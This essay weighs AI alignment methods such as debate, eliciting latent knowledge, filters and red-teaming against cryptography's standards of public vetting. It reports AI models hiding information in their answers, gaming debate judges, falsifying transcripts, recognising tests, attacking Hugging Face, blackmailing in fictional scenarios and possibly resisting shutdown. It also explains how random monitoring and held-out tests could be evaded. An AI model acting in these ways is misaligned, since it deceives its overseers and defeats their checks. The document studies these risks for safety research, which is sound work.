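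One prizewinning idea started from the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the diamond on it. The thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, so that its movement is barely visible on camera on the ninth attempt and not visible on the tenth. The two thefts are nearly identical, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about both, while a reporter that imitates a human viewer switches from "gone" to "still there". Trainers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would jump too.

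Another popular idea was to reward the reporter when a second AI found its answers useful, since true information ought to help. But the reporter could encode useful information for the second AI in its choice of words while giving people false answers. Some entrants limited the wording to prevent this. ARC replied that the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check.

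The main families of proposals made up about 90 percent of the entries, and ARC had a counterexample for each family. The problem remained unsolved. Most entries took approaches that ARC had already considered, so the public contest produced fewer new ideas than it might have. ARC also set the problem and judged the entries itself, and it admitted that it judged the two halves of the contest by inconsistent standards.

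A counterexample in this contest was a description, while an attack in a NIST contest can often be run as a program. ARC called some of its assumptions pessimistic and said the situations they involve might never arise in practice. The contest is good evidence that nobody had a method that works in the worst case, but much weaker evidence that every proposed method would fail on a real model.

### Debate

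Debate comes closest to a cryptographic protocol, because it has defined players, rules and theorems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. If one debater lies, the other has an incentive to expose the lie, so the judge may be able to settle questions too hard to settle alone.

Irving and colleagues supported this with a result from complexity theory. Their judge can take only a polynomial number of steps, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By checking answers directly, this judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial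 amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

A board game shows why debate helps. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within ten moves, counting both players' moves, and each move offers 20 choices. The judge can't check all 20^10 ways to play, which is about 10 trillion. Instead, the debater who answers "yes" plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If White can force a win, the first debater has a good reply to every move Black makes; otherwise, Black has a way to prevent it. One game therefore settles the question if both debaters play perfectly.

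Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent when it saw four.

Real debaters cannot search 10 trillion games, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presented protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can win with limited computation. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For a large program, that means documenting how every part works and why.

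### Obfuscated arguments

Debates are shorter if the debaters can break a claim into parts and argue about only one of them. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a serious problem that had come up in experiments, where a dishonest debater can break up a false claim so that neither side can find the false part.

For example, the dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it is not, it has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93. The debater splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into seven ranges (2–14, 15–27 and so on up to 80–92) and claims that none of them contains a divisor. The first six claims are true, but the last is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

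The honest debater can find 89 easily here, but not when the number is the product of two primes hundreds of digits long. A quick test proves that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, and the security of RSA depends on nobody being able to find them. Both debaters then know that one of the seven claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has a one in seven chance of guessing correctly, and has to guess again when the dishonest one divides the chosen range into seven smaller ones. The chance of guessing correctly in all of the first five rounds is one in 16,807.

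### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater does not have to find the false part. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of those claims are true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
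4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if she correctly says whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low, and the reward grows with the size of his error. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so that a debater who lies at the start is penalized when someone checks.

With the seven ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice's main claim is then certainly false, although each range has a 6/7 chance of containing no divisor. She doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate was off by only 1/7. If she divides that range into seven again, his error shrinks to 1/49, so she earns almost nothing from her lie.

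Now suppose the number is prime and Alice is honest. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities, and she can show only that he was wrong by 1/7, then by 1/49. The two situations are indistinguishable under the rules, so the rules reject the argument in both. Alice has to find an argument that is less sensitive to small changes in its parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. The argument from seven ranges has ρ = 7, since an error in any one of them is enough to overturn it. The claim that most studies of a drug found that it works is more stable if two-thirds of them did. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4 however many studies there are.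 If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one error would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

The theorem says that, in a debate with d rounds, an honest Alice who can answer every part of a ρ-stable argument has an expected payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. Against any strategy of Alice's, there is some strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to

(probability that her answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

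where Bob can make η smaller by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice expects at least 1/4,096. If her answers are right only 80 percent of the time, Bob can hold her to 0.8/4,096 plus η. Honesty therefore pays better, but only slightly, and developers would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal.

### What the debate theorems assume

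Alice has to know the answer to every part of her argument, and the argument has to be stable. Nobody has shown how often trained models can meet these conditions on real problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that arguments from many pieces of evidence will often be stable, but that mathematical proofs often will not be.

The theorem also proves only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs one with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers, so training would have to find such a strategy some other way. The size of Bob's strategy grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, and for seven parts that factor alone is about two million. The human judge also has to be right about the simple claims at the end, and the theorem does not deal with systematic human errors. Finally, the averages apply only to the mix of questions used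 in training.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a broader objection to the original result, which shows that a judge can use debate to certify answers to questions in PSPACE. A developer also needs the model to learn to answer those questions, and the result does not show that it will.

The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and corrected the error, then joined as authors. Readers can check a reduction line by line in this way, but they can't do the same with RLHF.

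Some of the same researchers have since improved the protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of its parts at random. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the studies support her when at most half do. At least a quarter of the studies she counts must then be misreported, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one. The chance that he does so in each of five rounds is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates would catch her with 99 percent probability. Checking every part of a five-level argument with 99 studies at each level would take more than nine billion checks.

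The guarantee now holds for each question separately, and Bob's honest strategy works whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers. Extending debate to more problems will therefore require further assumptions about how people judge. Cryptographers value such limits because they show which improvements are not worth looking for.

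### Debates between trained models

Kenton and colleagues also trained their mathematics model through debate. One copy proposed a solution to a problem, another criticised it, and the weaker judge voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
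|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6 percent |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7 percent |
| Checking against the correct answers | 77.3 percent |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain was only two percentage points, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. A developer without the correct answers would benefit more from that stability than from the gain.

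These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's replies. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, though it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They discuss similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Outsiders would struggle to repeat Kenton and colleagues' experiment exactly, because the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary.

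The choice of judge matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference between human and AI judges and describes earlier experiments as mixed. If the result holds up, tests with a weak AI judge may underestimate how well debate works with people. It would also be a problem for companies, because AI judges make the method cheap enough for large-scale training.

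Debate also relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found some support for this, since models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But their arguments against their own beliefs could be more elaborate and of higher quality. A model's beliefs may also be false, in which case it would be more persuasive when arguing for something untrue.

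None of this yet tests prover-estimator debate. Kenton and colleagues' critic gave no probabilities, and the debaters did not break the problem down round by round. Their results are therefore little evidence about the protocol in the theorem, whose guarantee does not cover the debates they ran.

### What cryptographers have proved about filters

Many companies put filters around a model to block harmful requests or answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, examines what such filters can guarantee when the model is untrusted. It shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model.

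The paper's main theorem is that, for any varied enough source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof is a reduction that assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a chosen amount of time to solve. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles, but the security of these puzzles is itself an assumption.

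Filtering the answers does not remove the difficulty. For any model, there is a standard of harm and a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by that standard. No efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues also extended the result to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

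These theorems prove only that some such model exists, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. A filter can therefore still block most harmful requests to a real model, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many it would miss. Ball and colleagues are right that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety for every model, but their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe is too strong as a prediction about every filter in use.

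They answer that weaknesses which look artificial have often led to real attacks. In 2016 someone stole more than $60 million by exploiting what had seemed a purely theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, though one theft cannot show how often such weaknesses lead to real attacks.

Goldwasser and others have also worked on a more positive approach, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention, in which a model proves to a simple checker that its answer is correct. This suits problems where "correct" has an exact definition, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "aligned".

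### Widely used and vetted

Wide use of RLHF and training on written rules has exposed many of their ordinary faults, because users notice faults that get in their way. But users rarely discover how a model behaves when it has a reason to hide something, just as years of phone calls did not show whether the A5/1 cipher could resist attack.

Debate does better on most of the seven questions, but it is still a research method, and its strongest guarantees apply to idealised debaters. Stability limits how fast errors grow from round to round, which gives debate a rule for combining the parts of one argument. No similar rule covers combining debate with RLHF, a constitution and a filter. A 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how debate might fit into a complete argument that a system is safe, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the sketch still has many gaps.

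| Question | RLHF | Constitution or specification | Deliberative alignment | Interpretability tools | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | No | Aims only | For named tests | Rarely | Yes, in theory |
| Stated adversary | No | No | No | No | A dishonest debater |
| Proof or reduction | No | No | No | No | Yes, with strong assumptions |
| Known conditions of use | Poorly known | Poorly known | Unknown outside the tests | Poorly known | Stated, but not verified for trained models |
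| Public attempts to refute it | Many failures published | Some case studies | Mostly by its developers | Some negative results | Yes, and they led to changes |
| Independent reproduction | On open models, not the companies' own | On open models, not the companies' own | Not on the original models | Mixed results | Theorems can be checked; experiments are mixed |
| Rule for combining parts | No | No | No | No | Within a debate only |

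## Where the comparison with cryptography holds and where it fails

Alignment has nothing as well vetted as AES, so a company cannot follow the cryptographers' rule simply by switching to a better-tested method. The distrust behind the rule might still be justified. The argument for it goes like this:

1. Designers are bad at finding the flaws in their own designs.
2. Capable outsiders who attack a design usually find them.
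3. People who design alignment methods are in the same position as people who design ciphers.
4. Therefore, everyone should presume that an alignment method is flawed until outsiders have attacked it and failed.

Most of the disagreement is about whether alignment designers are in the same position as designers of cryptography, but the claims about designers and outsiders also need some qualification.

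### Designers and their own mistakes

According to Schneier's law, a designer's failure to break his own cipher proves little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, tried to explain why in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In it, a computer security professional named Coral tells a philanthropist named Amber about the amateurs who keep reinventing the repeated-key XOR cipher. If you ask one of them what could go wrong, he may answer that the cipher is so strong that a user who forgets the password will lose the data forever. He is trying to think of problems, but he can't think like someone who wants to read the message.

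Coral says that a competent designer needs to show his design to other people because they may know techniques he does not, and that an amateur like this one needs them even more because he cannot look for an attack at all.

AI companies are not much like this amateur. OpenAI's own testers found the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and IBM's designers strengthened DES against an attack that outsiders did not know about. Colleagues whose job is to attack a design can therefore do much of what outsiders do. The premise holds for people judging their own work, but not for everyone in the same organisation. Colleagues can still share blind spots. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each had built its tests around the faults of its own models.

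### How much an outside attack can show

Outside review is useful evidence only if the reviewers would probably have found a flaw. Suppose that a fraction f of new designs have a serious flaw, and that the reviewers would all miss such a flaw with probability m. If they find nothing, the probability that the design is flawed is

f × m / (f × m + 1 − f).

The table uses invented numbers. In this example, 90 percent of new designs are flawed, and designers notice a flaw in their own work 20 percent of the time. A skilled outside team with full access finds a flaw 90 percent of the time, and a team with limited access does so 30 percent of the time. Each team's chance of finding a flaw is independent of the others'.

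| Who looked and found nothing | Chance that they would all miss a flaw | Chance that the design is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | 80 percent | 88 percent |
| The designer and one team with limited access | 56 percent | 83 percent |
| The designer and one team with full access | 8 percent | 42 percent |
| The designer and two teams with full access | 0.8 percent | 7 percent |

Neither the designer's own search nor a review with limited access changes the original 90 percent much. Reviewers of AI models often have limited access. In Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective, the only team that failed was the one limited to exchanging messages with the model. One small exercise is not enough to estimate a detection rate, but it suggests that a clean report from reviewers with such limited access should provide little reassurance.

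The base rate of broken designs is also harder to estimate for alignment than for cryptography. Of the 190 contest entries that Fluri and colleagues list, 51 have a known practical attack, which gives cryptographers a rough minimum. Nobody can produce a similar count for alignment methods, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a break.

A method can also look good because few people have examined it. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk and has worked in cryptography, suspected that a research approach of Paul Christiano's looked more promising than MIRI's only because it was less mature and had received less criticism. He estimated that it had attracted at most a tenth as much online discussion. Some people had apparently studied it without writing down their objections, so other readers didn't learn of them.

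*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* describes Christiano's proposal to make attacks part of training. A "red team" gets access to the trained model and tries to invent a believable situation in which the model would fail disastrously. Developers add each example the team finds to the training data and repeat the process until the team can find no more, which is some evidence that the model is safe.

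However, the developers are then training the model on the kind of test it has to pass. A model could learn to behave well in situations that look like the red team's inventions, just as OpenAI's models became better at recognising tests after their anti-scheming training. The red team's later failures would then be weaker evidence than its first. According to the same article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that red teams hired during training could not catch everything that users found after release.

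### Yudkowsky's case for thinking like an attacker

The comparison with cryptography holds well for users who try to get models to ignore their training, because ciphers also have to withstand attackers who want to read the messages. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, Christiano went further and suggested that every alignment problem is a security problem, and vice versa. An AI system has to work even when people attack it, and if it can fail badly on its own, someone will probably cause that failure deliberately first.

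Yudkowsky argues that the comparison does not require an adversary, so it can hold even when no user is attacking. His character Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them, or one in 10^2300, make it misbehave. Someone testing a billion random inputs a second would never see the program fail, but an attacker who understands it might find a bad input in an afternoon. Coral explains that the difference comes from something selecting for unusual outcomes instead of meeting them by accident.

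Training an AI model also involves selection. It repeatedly changes the model in whatever direction raises its score, which can produce ways of scoring well that the developers never considered. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model's scores kept rising while its answers got worse. Training produced answers that exploited the judge's weaknesses, even though nobody was trying to fool the judge. This is good evidence that a method that looked sound beforehand can fail under the pressure of training.

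Yudkowsky recommends a way to design systems that withstand this pressure. He thinks ordinary programmers imagine particular attacks and block them. To protect a file of passwords, they might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk, then encrypt that key and hide another one. But an attacker who can read the whole disk gets all the keys. A better designer stores only a hash of each password, from which the password is hard to recover. The system can still check what a user types, and its security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

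Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. He suggested measuring how fast a system was improving, in case it had a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. Someone replied that such fast progress seemed unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the designer should not have to guess. The system could suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. He argued that this would make it safe at any speed, if the mechanism worked.

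He is also sceptical of combining many weak defences. Coral predicts that if an amateur applied twenty of his own ciphers one after another, an NSA intern would break the result in an afternoon. She thinks extra defences are worth having, but there should be one main defence simple enough to understand and strong enough to rely on. This would be a demanding standard for AI companies, which combine several alignment methods and filters, none of which can serve as the main defence.

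### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects this approach in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview. He sees no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which alignment research will be difficult or useful, since most fields are not like computer security. Machine learning regularly surprises even its own specialists, so Pope thinks people should be wary of applying intuitions from other fields to it.

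He gives an example in which such an intuition was wrong. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by training two networks against each other, could not have worked on the first attempt. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, reported that they did, after less than a day's work. One case doesn't show how often new ideas in machine learning work on the first try, but it is evidence against assuming that a complicated training method must fail at first.

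Pope objects mainly that training usually involves no intelligent opponent. If a security system blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none. But he considers the alignment problem nearly solved if a technique produces a model with good values 99 percent of the time, because the training algorithm will not look for a way around the technique.

An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts against a defence that stops 99 percent of them has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05, and can then repeat the successful attack as often as he likes. A company that trains one model with Pope's technique has only a 1 percent chance of getting a badly aligned one. But if companies trained 100 models this way, the chance that at least one would be badly aligned would be 63 percent, even with no attacker. Whether 99 percent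 is good enough therefore depends on how many models there are and how much damage a single bad one could do.

Pope's figure also concerns the share of models that turn out well, not the share of conversations in which one model behaves well. These can differ because a model with good values might still make mistakes, and a model that behaves well in 99 percent of conversations might have bad values that it shows only in the other 1 percent.

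### Why a well-aligned system would not be an opponent

Unlike a cipher, an AI system might help its owner by avoiding attackers. If it shares its developers' aims, it has no reason to search for gaps in its own safeguards. Pope notes that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its rules, although clever users could do so quite easily when he wrote.

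Pope compares an AI system with weaknesses to a person. Torture, hunger or exhaustion could make almost anyone act badly, but we do not conclude that everyone has bad values. People try to avoid these situations. An AI system that knew it had weaknesses and did not want anyone to exploit them could likewise take steps to protect itself. Pope thinks such a system would be much easier to build than one that withstands every possible input.

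Yudkowsky shares the aim of building an AI that is not hostile in the first place. He argues in his dialogue that developers should never build a system that searches for ways to hurt them and then rely on the search to fail. Pope acknowledges this agreement but says Yudkowsky thinks the aim is much harder to achieve. Pope also accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an intelligent adversary. He denies only that this future possibility means today's work on training is adversarial.

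They therefore disagree mainly about what developers may assume before knowing whether a system is aligned. An aligned system's cooperation makes up for many weaknesses in the safeguards. But a capable misaligned system may also cooperate during tests, for other reasons, and developers may mistake this for good values. They therefore cannot use cooperation as their main evidence of alignment. Pope's argument explains why success would be stable, but it does not give developers a way to check that they have succeeded.

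Events since 2023 have made it harder to separate training from the later problem of a hostile system. OpenAI's models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. The company's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. These incidents show that trained models sometimes work against the people testing them, but not that they have a long-term plan to do so. Companies now also use models to write training data and judge other models, so a faulty model could affect how the next one turns out, though Pope is still right that the training algorithm itself is not an opponent.

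Confining a model is one part of the problem that would remain close to computer security however clever models became. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* mentions work by Christine Peterson and others on software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its security specification. To the extent that the proof covers the possible attacks, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference. Developers could use such software to confine a model, but the proof would apply to the software and not to the model's values.

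A commenter under *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* raises a different objection, arguing that Yudkowsky's circle uses "security mindset" in an unusual sense and that security professionals give credit for a suspected failure only when someone can demonstrate it. Security professionals do treat many reports this way, but they do not always wait for a working attack. As Yudkowsky's dialogue mentions, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole, with good reason, since attackers have often turned crashes into break-ins. Alignment researchers have a much shorter record of which odd behaviours lead to serious harm, so their warnings are harder to check.

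### Dai's random number generator

Cryptographers can settle many disputes about a design by breaking it. *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) gives an example from Dai's internship in the cryptography research department of a large software company. Someone in another department had invented a pseudorandom number generator for a product and rejected the usual advice to choose an established one. Dai's boss decided to convince him with a practical attack that would predict the generator's future output from its past output, without the secret starting value.

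None of the department's three permanent cryptographers specialised in this kind of codebreaking, and an intern's time was cheaper, so Dai got the job. He had no experience of it either, but he quickly found what he calls a clean attack. The inventor gave up and used an established algorithm. Dai thinks everyone in cryptography learns from such episodes how easy it is to be overconfident.

Dai finds no equivalent in the philosophical parts of alignment. Metaethics, the subject of his title, is the study of what moral values are. He explained to a commenter how a mistake in metaethics could lead to a dangerous AI. Developers should perhaps build a system that finds and follows moral truths if these exist independently of anyone's opinion, but building one could be disastrous if they don't. And if developers assume that people cannot be wrong about their own values, they will not design an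 AI to help people think about them. Dai suspects that many alignment researchers make such assumptions without noticing.

When a critic shows that a philosophical theory has a strange consequence, its supporter can accept the consequence and keep the theory. Dai has often tried to change people's minds by pointing out such consequences and has almost always failed. Philosophy also has no accepted "standard libraries" that people could use instead of their own theories. When a commenter asked Dai to write one, someone replied that nobody could, because the existing theories contradict one another and at most one is correct.

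### What the commenters objected to

One commenter said the rule against homegrown cryptography suits software engineers but not cryptographers, who would never invent anything if they followed it. Readers of LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted, seemed to the commenter more like the cryptographers. Dai replied that he had already addressed this in a footnote. People could keep inventing theories, he said, but should not be so confident in them that they would build highly consequential systems on them. Cryptographers make the same distinction between research and deployment.

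Another commenter objected that programmers can follow the rule only because there are good libraries that nobody has broken, while every well-studied theory in metaethics has known problems. Dai answered that the two fields have overconfidence in common. Philosophers confidently hold positions that contradict each other, so many of them must be wrong, and they have explored only a tiny part of the possible arguments. His answer supports caution about one's own theory, but not the other half of the cryptographers' advice, which is to prefer an established one.

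A third commenter doubted that disagreement should make people less confident. If two groups have opposite intuitions, tracing where each comes from may show that one is unreliable. This is a reasonable way to make progress, but both sides have to accept the same explanation of the intuitions, and they may disagree about that too.

Someone else predicted that people who took Dai's advice would go along with those around them. That would be harmful, because a group that discouraged dissent could repeat, on a larger scale, Babbage and Gilbert's mistake of treating agreement as evidence.

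### How far the maxim reaches

Schneier also advised that when people claim a system is secure, we should judge them by asking what they have broken. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* applies this to alignment. It advises people who want to demonstrate competence to find flaws in existing proposals before they try to solve whole problems.

A commenter there replied that modern cryptography does not work like this, except perhaps in the design of ciphers. "We couldn't break it" is usually the best anyone can say about a cipher. The commenter thought researchers could say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. A second commenter answered that in computer security generally, breaking a widely used system brings prestige and shows competence. The first commenter then explained that they were objecting to Arbital's page, not to Schneier, whose views they did not know.

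The two commenters were partly discussing different things. The first was talking about what evidence a design can have, and the second about how people show they are competent. On the question of evidence, the first commenter is right about some alignment research. The debate theorems, for example, come with proofs that a critic can check. But RLHF and training on a written constitution have no such proofs. A company using those methods is still in much the same position as a cipher designer, because it can say little more than that capable people tried to make the model misbehave and failed.

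### Broken keys and failure rates

Cryptanalysts can also say how close they are to breaking a cipher, because they can measure its security margin. For AES, the margin is still three rounds. Matthew Green notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the full cipher has been a standard since 2001 and has withstood serious attacks, including a good deal of private testing by the NSA. Alignment researchers have no similar measure. They can test smaller models or easier situations, but nobody knows how to tell from the results how close a more capable model is to failing.

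The output of an attack on a cryptographic scheme can also prove that the attack works. Anyone who sees Anthropic's program forge one valid signature knows that HAWK-256 is broken, even if the program failed on many other keys. A signature scheme that often lets strangers forge signatures is useless.

Alignment failures are usually a matter of frequency. In Anthropic's fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9 percent of samples. A single example shows that o3 can do this, but its developers had never promised that it could not. Critics and defenders can argue about whether the scenarios were realistic, whether the model recognised them as fiction, and whether 9 percent is a lot. Arguments like these could not defend a cipher after someone had recovered its key.

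Low failure rates are also hard to establish. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p. OpenAI's scheming exercise ran 13 situations 100 times each, or 1,300 runs. Even if a model had passed every one, its failure rate in such situations could be as high as about 0.23 percent, or roughly 2,300 failures in a million tasks. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and if the model can tell the two apart, no number of successful tests will give a reliable limit.

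Alignment research does have some clean attacks. A researcher who gets a prohibited request past a filter has refuted the claim that it blocks all such requests, and anyone can repeat the attack. The builder-breaker game for eliciting latent knowledge produced counterexamples that entrants had to answer. Dai's complaint applies most strongly to philosophical assumptions and much less to methods that come with a definite claim. If companies made more definite claims, critics could refute more of them.

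### Failures that people could repair

Cryptography got better partly because its failures were survivable. After researchers broke WEP, the Wi-Fi industry replaced it with WPA in 2003 and then WPA2 in 2004. Around 2010, London began issuing Oyster cards with a different chip that used standard encryption. Mobile operators were slower. The stronger cipher A5/3 was available by 2003, but in December 2009 Nohl was still trying to embarrass them into giving up A5/1.

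People kept using the broken systems for years, apparently with limited harm. Transport companies could look for copied cards in their central records, and Wi-Fi users often had a second layer of encryption on sensitive websites. Bellovin, who strongly advises against homemade cryptography, conceded in *Doing Crypto* that hackers outside major governments had made very few known attacks on bad cryptography.

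The exception for governments is large. Intelligence agencies do not announce what they can read, so designers cannot learn from their attacks. Replacing a broken cipher protects future calls, but not calls that someone has already recorded or secrets an eavesdropper has already learned. TEA1 stayed in use for more than two decades before outsiders published its weakness, which foreign agencies may have known about much earlier.

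Many AI failures are easier to repair than broken ciphers. NXP could not change the cipher in 200 million cards already in use, but OpenAI can withdraw a model from its servers in a day, though a company that has released a model's weights cannot recall every copy. OpenAI stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face and let outside investigators study their transcripts. If all alignment failures could be stopped and studied this way, companies could learn from them as cryptographers did, and probably faster.

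Yudkowsky worries that developers will not be able to recover from some failures. In his dialogue, he warns designers not to assume that an operator will react faster than a disaster unfolds. A system much more capable than the people in charge of it might also stop them from switching it off or correcting it. Developers would then have no second attempt, so a method that needed several rounds of failure and repair would never become safe.

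In the interview that Pope was answering, Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics" who understand why things are hard. Cryptographers had already learned this from failures that society could withstand. Pope replied that experienced cynics can also be wrong. Learning theorists had good theoretical reasons to expect that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new, and they changed their minds only when the networks worked.

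Pope's example is a good reason not to treat pessimism as expertise. But the theorists' mistake did little harm, because anyone could train a network and see what happened. If an unrecoverable AI failure is possible, nobody can safely test for it in the same way. None has happened, so we can't estimate the likelihood from past cases, and the repairable failures of current models are weak evidence about it. The possibility matters most for systems that could resist correction. A company whose chatbot flatters its users can release an imperfect method, watch for complaints and fix it, much as the Wi-Fi industry did with WEP.

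## What to publish, and what to do while nothing is vetted

An AI company deciding how much to publish about its alignment methods can try applying Kerckhoffs's distinction between the design, which an enemy may learn, and the key, which must stay secret. The company first has to find something that can serve as the key, which means a secret it can easily replace after a leak.

### What could serve as the key

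A model's weights are secret, but replacing them means training another model. The training recipe is the design, so a method that works only while nobody knows the recipe violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Better secrets are test questions that developers keep out of the training data and the random choice of which actions someone will check.

Random checks come closest to a real key. Suppose a company examines 5 percent of an AI agent's actions, picked at random, and its reviewers recognise every covert action they look at. The company can publish all of this, because the agent still can't predict which actions will be examined. If the agent takes 100 covert actions, the chance that none is examined is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The company draws a new sample every day, so knowing an old one doesn't help the agent. A filter that blocks a fixed list of suspicious words, by contrast, stops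 working once someone learns the list.

Held-out questions are harder to replace, and testing with them can expose them, because an outside tester usually has to send them to the company's servers. OpenAI has given outside testers zero data retention where they needed it, meaning it does not store what they send.

Repeated use can also make a test less reliable, even if nobody reads the questions. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a model on the same 100 questions, and each version would pass 80 percent of such questions in the long run. Luck typically moves each score by about four percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will probably score around 87 percent. If the developers pick that version and report its score, they will overstate how well it behaves, and they will need new questions to measure by how much.

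Unlike an attacker who knows how AES works but lacks the key, a model can benefit from knowing how a test works even if it has never seen the questions. Companies train models on internet text that may include papers and news reports about earlier tests. A model trained on reports of the fictional blackmail scenarios might recognise a new one by its plot, even if the developers have changed every name and detail.

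Developers can try to remove such documents from the training data, but a model may still guess from an implausible situation that someone is testing it. They can also build tests from the model's ordinary work, or check real work at random, so that there are fewer signs of a test. Those checks would miss behaviour that appears only rarely, so developers still need invented scenarios to find it, and they have good reason to keep the current ones secret.

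A company could follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing its method, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's claim that the method would still work if it were public.

### What computer security learned about openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, asked what AI developers could learn from computer security's long debate about secrecy. They accept that hiding the details of a well-built system can make attacks harder. But they object to relying on secrecy, because this creates a false sense of security and, in the field's experience, tends to make systems weaker over time. They do not ask anyone to disclose every detail.

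Hall and colleagues conclude that developers should state what a system does not protect against. Security engineers write a threat model, which lists the attacks a system should withstand and under what conditions. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have put more work into positive guarantees than into negative ones. They want a description complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether it is covered. For OpenAI's anti-scheming training, the listed gaps would have to include models that recognise when they are being tested.

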